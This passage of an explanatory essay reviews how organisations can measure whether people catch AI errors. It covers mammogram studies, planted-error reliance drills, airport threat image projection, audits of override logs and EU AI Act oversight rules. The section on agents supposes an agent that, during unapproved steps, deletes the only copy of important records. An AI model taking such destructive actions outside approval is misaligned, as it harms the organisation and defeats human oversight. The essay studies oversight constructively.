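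The mammogram study is about rare cancers, not rare AI mistakes. Experiments on *computer-aided detection*, software that marks suspicious areas of a scan, are more relevant to AI mistakes. In these experiments, missing a cancer that the software marked is underreliance, and missing one that it failed to mark is overreliance. The total number of missed cancers combines both kinds of error.

Kunar's participants were untrained people who each searched 1,000 mammograms per condition for cancers that the researcher had edited into 100 of them. The software correctly marked 60 of the cancers, marked the wrong place in 20 cases, and marked nothing in the other 20. It also marked a quarter of the healthy images. Participants missed 29 per cent of the cancers when the marks appeared with the image, and 21 per cent when they searched without the marks before seeing them. Among correctly marked cancers,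 however, they missed 6 per cent when the marks appeared with the image and 11 per cent when the marks came later. Showing the marks later therefore made people somewhat more likely to reject good advice.

The totals imply that people who saw the marks immediately missed between 40 and 64 per cent of the cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly, depending on how Kunar averaged the results. Showing the marks later significantly reduced misses when the software had marked the wrong place, but not when it had marked nothing.

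Even that improvement may not mean that people caught the software's errors. Participants said only whether a cancer was present, not where it was. Someone who believed a mark in the wrong place would answer "present" and get credit for finding the cancer. Kunar recommends that future studies ask people to show the location. In any test of reliance, people can accept wrong advice and still give the right final answer.

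*The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) replaced the marks with a message beside the image. In four experiments with 152 people in total, some participants saw a message only when the software suspected cancer, while others also saw "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" on the remaining images. The gap between misses on unflagged and flagged cancers was larger for people who saw a message on every image. Patterson and Kunar call this gap overreliance, but it would also appear if correct flags helped people and missing flags did no harm. They could not separate the two explanations because they had no group without AI, which they suggest adding.

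Although cancers were rare in these experiments, the AI software was often wrong. It erred on 265 of Kunar's 1,000 images and on a third of Patterson and Kunar's. Kunar describes a letter-search experiment by Drew and colleagues in which incorrect marks harmed performance more when targets were rare.

Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment directly varied how often the AI was wrong. But the error rate started at 10 per cent and only rose, always in the same order, so the results cannot show how people treat an AI that is wrong once in 200 or once in 10,000 decisions. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to an AI with common errors or one with rare errors, and include the same severe failures in both. Any difference in how often people caught those failures would come from how often the AI was wrong.

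Until somebody runs that experiment with very rare errors, organisations should be cautious about training that works in a test with many errors. Kunar and Watson (2023) show why in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*. When half the images contained a target, a strong warning about the software's mistakes reduced both false alarms and misses on incorrectly marked images. When only a tenth did, the same kind of warning still reduced false alarms but not misses. An evaluator who had tested the warning only at 50 per cent would have wrongly expected it to reduce misses at the lower rate too.

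### Planting known errors in ordinary work

Another way to get enough cases is to insert known errors into real work, rarely enough that people behave as usual. This was feasible in the mammogram study, where none of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use the method routinely to check how many cancers their staff miss.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing the same with AI advice. In a *reliance drill*, an investigator secretly puts a mistake in the AI's output and records whether the user rejects it. The paper compares this to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. In its main example, an AI drafts doctors' replies to patients, and about one draft in 1,000 contains a planted medical error. If a doctor tries to send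 one of these drafts, the software blocks it and flags the doctor as possibly overreliant.

The paper reports no trial of this proposal, but it describes one that somebody could run. At least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two planted errors followed by feedback. Comparing the groups could show whether drills make people more careful. But one or two planted errors are too few to judge any particular student by, since somebody who catches half of all errors passes a single drill half the time.

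**Which errors to plant.** To measure the catch rate for severe failures, an organisation has to plant severe failures, not spelling mistakes. Hunter and colleagues suggest varying how serious and how obvious the planted mistakes are when nobody knows in advance how serious or obvious they should be. They define overreliance as following advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone, so an organisation should first check that staff working without AI can spot the planted mistake.

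Planting errors rarely keeps the work realistic but makes the test slow. If the AI makes one real severe failure in 10,000 drafts, a doctor who sends 50 AI-drafted emails a day will see one every 200 days on average.

| Planted errors | Emails needed for 60 planted errors | Working days | Planted errors for each real severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 60,000 | 1,200 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 6,000 | 120 | 100 |
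| 1 in 20 | 1,200 | 24 | 500 |

Testing one doctor to the standard of 60 planted errors would take more than five years at the rate Hunter and colleagues suggest. At one in 20, it would take about a month, but the doctor would soon learn to expect errors, and the result would no longer reflect ordinary work. A department of 30 doctors would see 60 planted errors in 40 working days at the suggested rate, but the result would apply only to the department as a whole. Individual doctors would need a separate test in a training setting, where they would probably catch a larger share of errors than at work.

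**Planted errors may not resemble real ones.** Hunter and colleagues show how to produce errors in bulk by instructing a language model to give a false answer and make it convincing. Such errors may be harder to notice than accidental ones, or easier if the model falls into a recognisable style. An organisation could instead reuse the AI's real past failures, but it will mostly know about those that somebody caught, which tend to be easier to notice. Evans and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by including some mammograms that radiologists had read as normal one or two years before a later screening found the cancer. The equivalent for AI advice is to include failures that people accepted and that were discovered only later.

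A planted error must not cause harm, for example by reaching a patient. In the mammogram study, the researchers gave the inserted cases fictitious names and blocked them from the official record. The radiologists learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file an abnormal report. In the email example, the software has to quickly stop the message and supply the correct information. Hunter and colleagues suggest letting doctors suspend drills in an emergency. They rule out drills in live nuclear command and control, where a false message would be too dangerous, and recommend training exercises there instead. Even in less extreme cases, planting a severe failure is often hardest to justify in the decisions where one would matter most.

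Staff may resent a system that tries to trick them with planted errors, or switch to AI tools that their employer does not monitor. They may also start rejecting good advice, so an organisation should track needless overrides too. Hunter and colleagues recommend explaining each drill afterwards and monitoring morale. Feedback also affects the measurement, because staff who have just learned about a planted dosage error will look for dosage errors, and their catch rate may improve only for those. Testing staff on kinds of error left out of the feedback would show whether they have become more careful in general.

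### Planted threats at airports

Airports have used planted errors on a large scale. Real weapons hardly ever appear in the X-ray images of luggage that security officers check. *Threat image projection* adds pre-recorded images of weapons or bombs to some of these images and records whether the officer notices them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that many countries require it, and that it is used to improve detection and to identify officers whose detection is too poor.

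They also examined whether the images look real. For example, a projected gun may appear in an unrealistic position. If such a flaw makes the gun easier to notice, the recorded detection rate will be too high, and officers may learn to look for the flaw instead of the gun. Planted errors in AI advice could cause the same problem if they differ in tone or format from the AI's usual output.

Data may be collected but not used. In 2016 the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that airports had not sent all their results to the national database, partly because software was incompatible and uploading was not automatic. This limited the use of the results for training. A related GAO report found that some airports had not reported test data for officers between 2009 and 2014, that officials did not systematically analyse results for national trends, and that pass rates from one undercover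 testing programme were unreliable.

An organisation that plants AI errors throughout the day could also find out when its reviewers become less alert. The EU lets security officers inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, to prevent their performance from declining, but little is known about how performance changes over that period, according to the dissertation *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*.

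Airport screening shows that an industry can run planted tests for years, but a hospital cannot use detection rates from luggage screening to estimate how many AI errors its doctors will catch. Airport officers look for weapons without any advice that the bag is safe, whereas doctors reviewing AI advice have to notice that a plausible recommendation is wrong.

### What everyday records can show

An organisation that cannot plant errors can still use its own logs. The override rate is the easiest number to calculate from them and the easiest to misread. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS says that this may reflect trust but also raises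 the question of how much independent judgement the officers exercised.

The same override rate can reflect good or poor reliance. If VioGén were wrong in 5 per cent of cases, officers who overrode 5 per cent of its recommendations might have caught every error or none. The right override rate also depends on how often the AI is wrong, which the observed override rate does not show.

People may also override rarely because they are not free to do so. EDPS describes an algorithm that sorted Polish job seekers into three groups between 2014 and 2019. Employment advisers were formally allowed to change its classifications, but some local managers discouraged changes or forbade them.

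Changes over time are just as ambiguous. Suppose reviewer A's override rate falls from 4.5 to about 2.3 per cent. This could mean that an upgrade cut the AI's error rate from 5 to 0.5 per cent while A stayed as careful as before, or that the AI stayed the same and A stopped checking half the cases.

To tell these apart, somebody has to check recommendations that people accepted. B accepts 955 of them, nine of which are severe failures. A random audit of 100 of these has a 37 per cent chance of finding no severe failures. If all nine occur in the 200 high-stakes decisions, as in the earlier example, auditors can draw the 100 cases from the 195 high-stakes recommendations that B accepted. The chance of finding none then falls to about 0.1 per cent.

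An audit of this kind also gives an estimate of the catch rate. If the auditors find five severe failures in their 100 cases, B probably accepted about 5 × 195 ÷ 100, or 9.75. B caught one more, so the estimated catch rate is 1 ÷ 10.75, or about 9 per cent, close to the true 10 per cent. The auditors have to judge each case before they see the AI's answer, or they may accept the same mistakes that B did.

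EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the AI's confidence is low. Sampling by risk is better for finding severe failures, because auditors who concentrate on low-confidence cases will rarely see the AI's confident mistakes. EDPS also points out that sampling happens after the decision, when the harm may already have occurred. If an audit finds a fatal dose, for example, the hospital can use that finding only to prevent later ones.

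Organisations need to measure catch rates repeatedly because reviewers' performance can change. Gaube and colleagues warn that reliance on AI can erode the expertise that overseers need, since people practise less and get less feedback on their own judgement. A good result in a reviewer's first month may no longer hold two years later. But to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in a team's catch rate from 90 to 70 per cent, an organisation needs about 60 severe failures in each of the two periods it compares. Most organisations could get that many only by planting errors.

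Public incident records cover far more organisations, but they are even less suited to measuring rates. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, used three language models to classify 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful events involving AI. An incident counted as overreliance only if all three models labelled it as a case of people relying on an AI without adequate checking. The number of these incidents rose between 2015 and 2025 as AI use spread, and they made up a sustained share of all reported incidents.

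The database doesn't record the errors that people caught or the times the AI was right. A rise in incidents could therefore mean more carelessness, more use or more reporting. An organisation can still use the database to find examples of severe failures that happened elsewhere and plant versions of them in its own work.

### Language models and agents

Many of these methods assume that a person either accepts or overrides a recommendation, but a language model's output may be only partly right. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the output's fluent, confident style makes errors harder to notice. They mention lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that did not exist. If a lawyer rewrites half of a brief drafted by a language model but keeps the invented citations, the review would look careful in a log of edits.

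A better measure is whether each important error remains in the final document. For example, an evaluator could plant one false citation in a draft and check whether it is still there when the lawyer approves the text. The result is a clear yes or no, even if nobody could say whether the draft as a whole was right. This works less well for omissions, because an evaluator who removes a decisive precedent from a draft has to check whether the lawyer found it.

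The four counts can miss severe failures by AI agents, which carry out a series of actions by themselves. Suppose an agent takes 500 steps to reorganise a company's files and asks for approval on five of them. A manager correctly approves all five, but one of the other 495 steps deletes the only copy of some important records. The deletion appears in none of the four counts, because the manager had no recommendation to accept or override. A catch rate for agents should therefore include every severe failure, whether or not the agent asked for approval.

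The test should record when the person intervened, because noticing a deletion the next day does not help if nobody can undo it. Gaube and colleagues observe that real-time human oversight may be infeasible for systems of several interacting agents, and that such systems may also need restrictions built in before deployment. If a test in a safe copy of the system shows that people cannot stop a harmful action in time, more vigilance will not solve the problem. The organisation should prevent the agent from taking that action or make it wait for approval.

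### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025), providers have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers should be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or override its output, and stop it safely.

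The article does not require anyone to measure what share of errors overseers detect. It sets no minimum for that share and prescribes no test for overreliance. Langer, Lazar and Baum say that setting a clear standard for "effective" oversight is still a challenge and that standards bodies are working on the details. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

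One way to check compliance is with a list of questions, such as whether the overseer has learned about overreliance, has received training and has a stop button. Another is to test whether overseers detect and correct errors. Lists are cheap but may miss what matters. Tests require expertise and money, may have to be repeated when the AI or the staff change, and may not carry over from one workplace to another. Small companies would find them especially hard to afford.

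Reviewer C could satisfy the list by completing the training, explaining what overreliance is and sitting next to a working stop button, and still accept all ten severe failures. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the approaches, for instance by running a test when the list does not give a clear result. But C's employer would get a clear result from the list, so nobody would run the test.

The stakes would be a better trigger. Under Article 14, oversight measures should already be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Regulators could apply the same principle to evidence. Where accepting one wrong recommendation could kill someone, they could ask for a measured catch rate, its confidence interval and the needless override rate. A company whose system poses smaller risks could still use the list.
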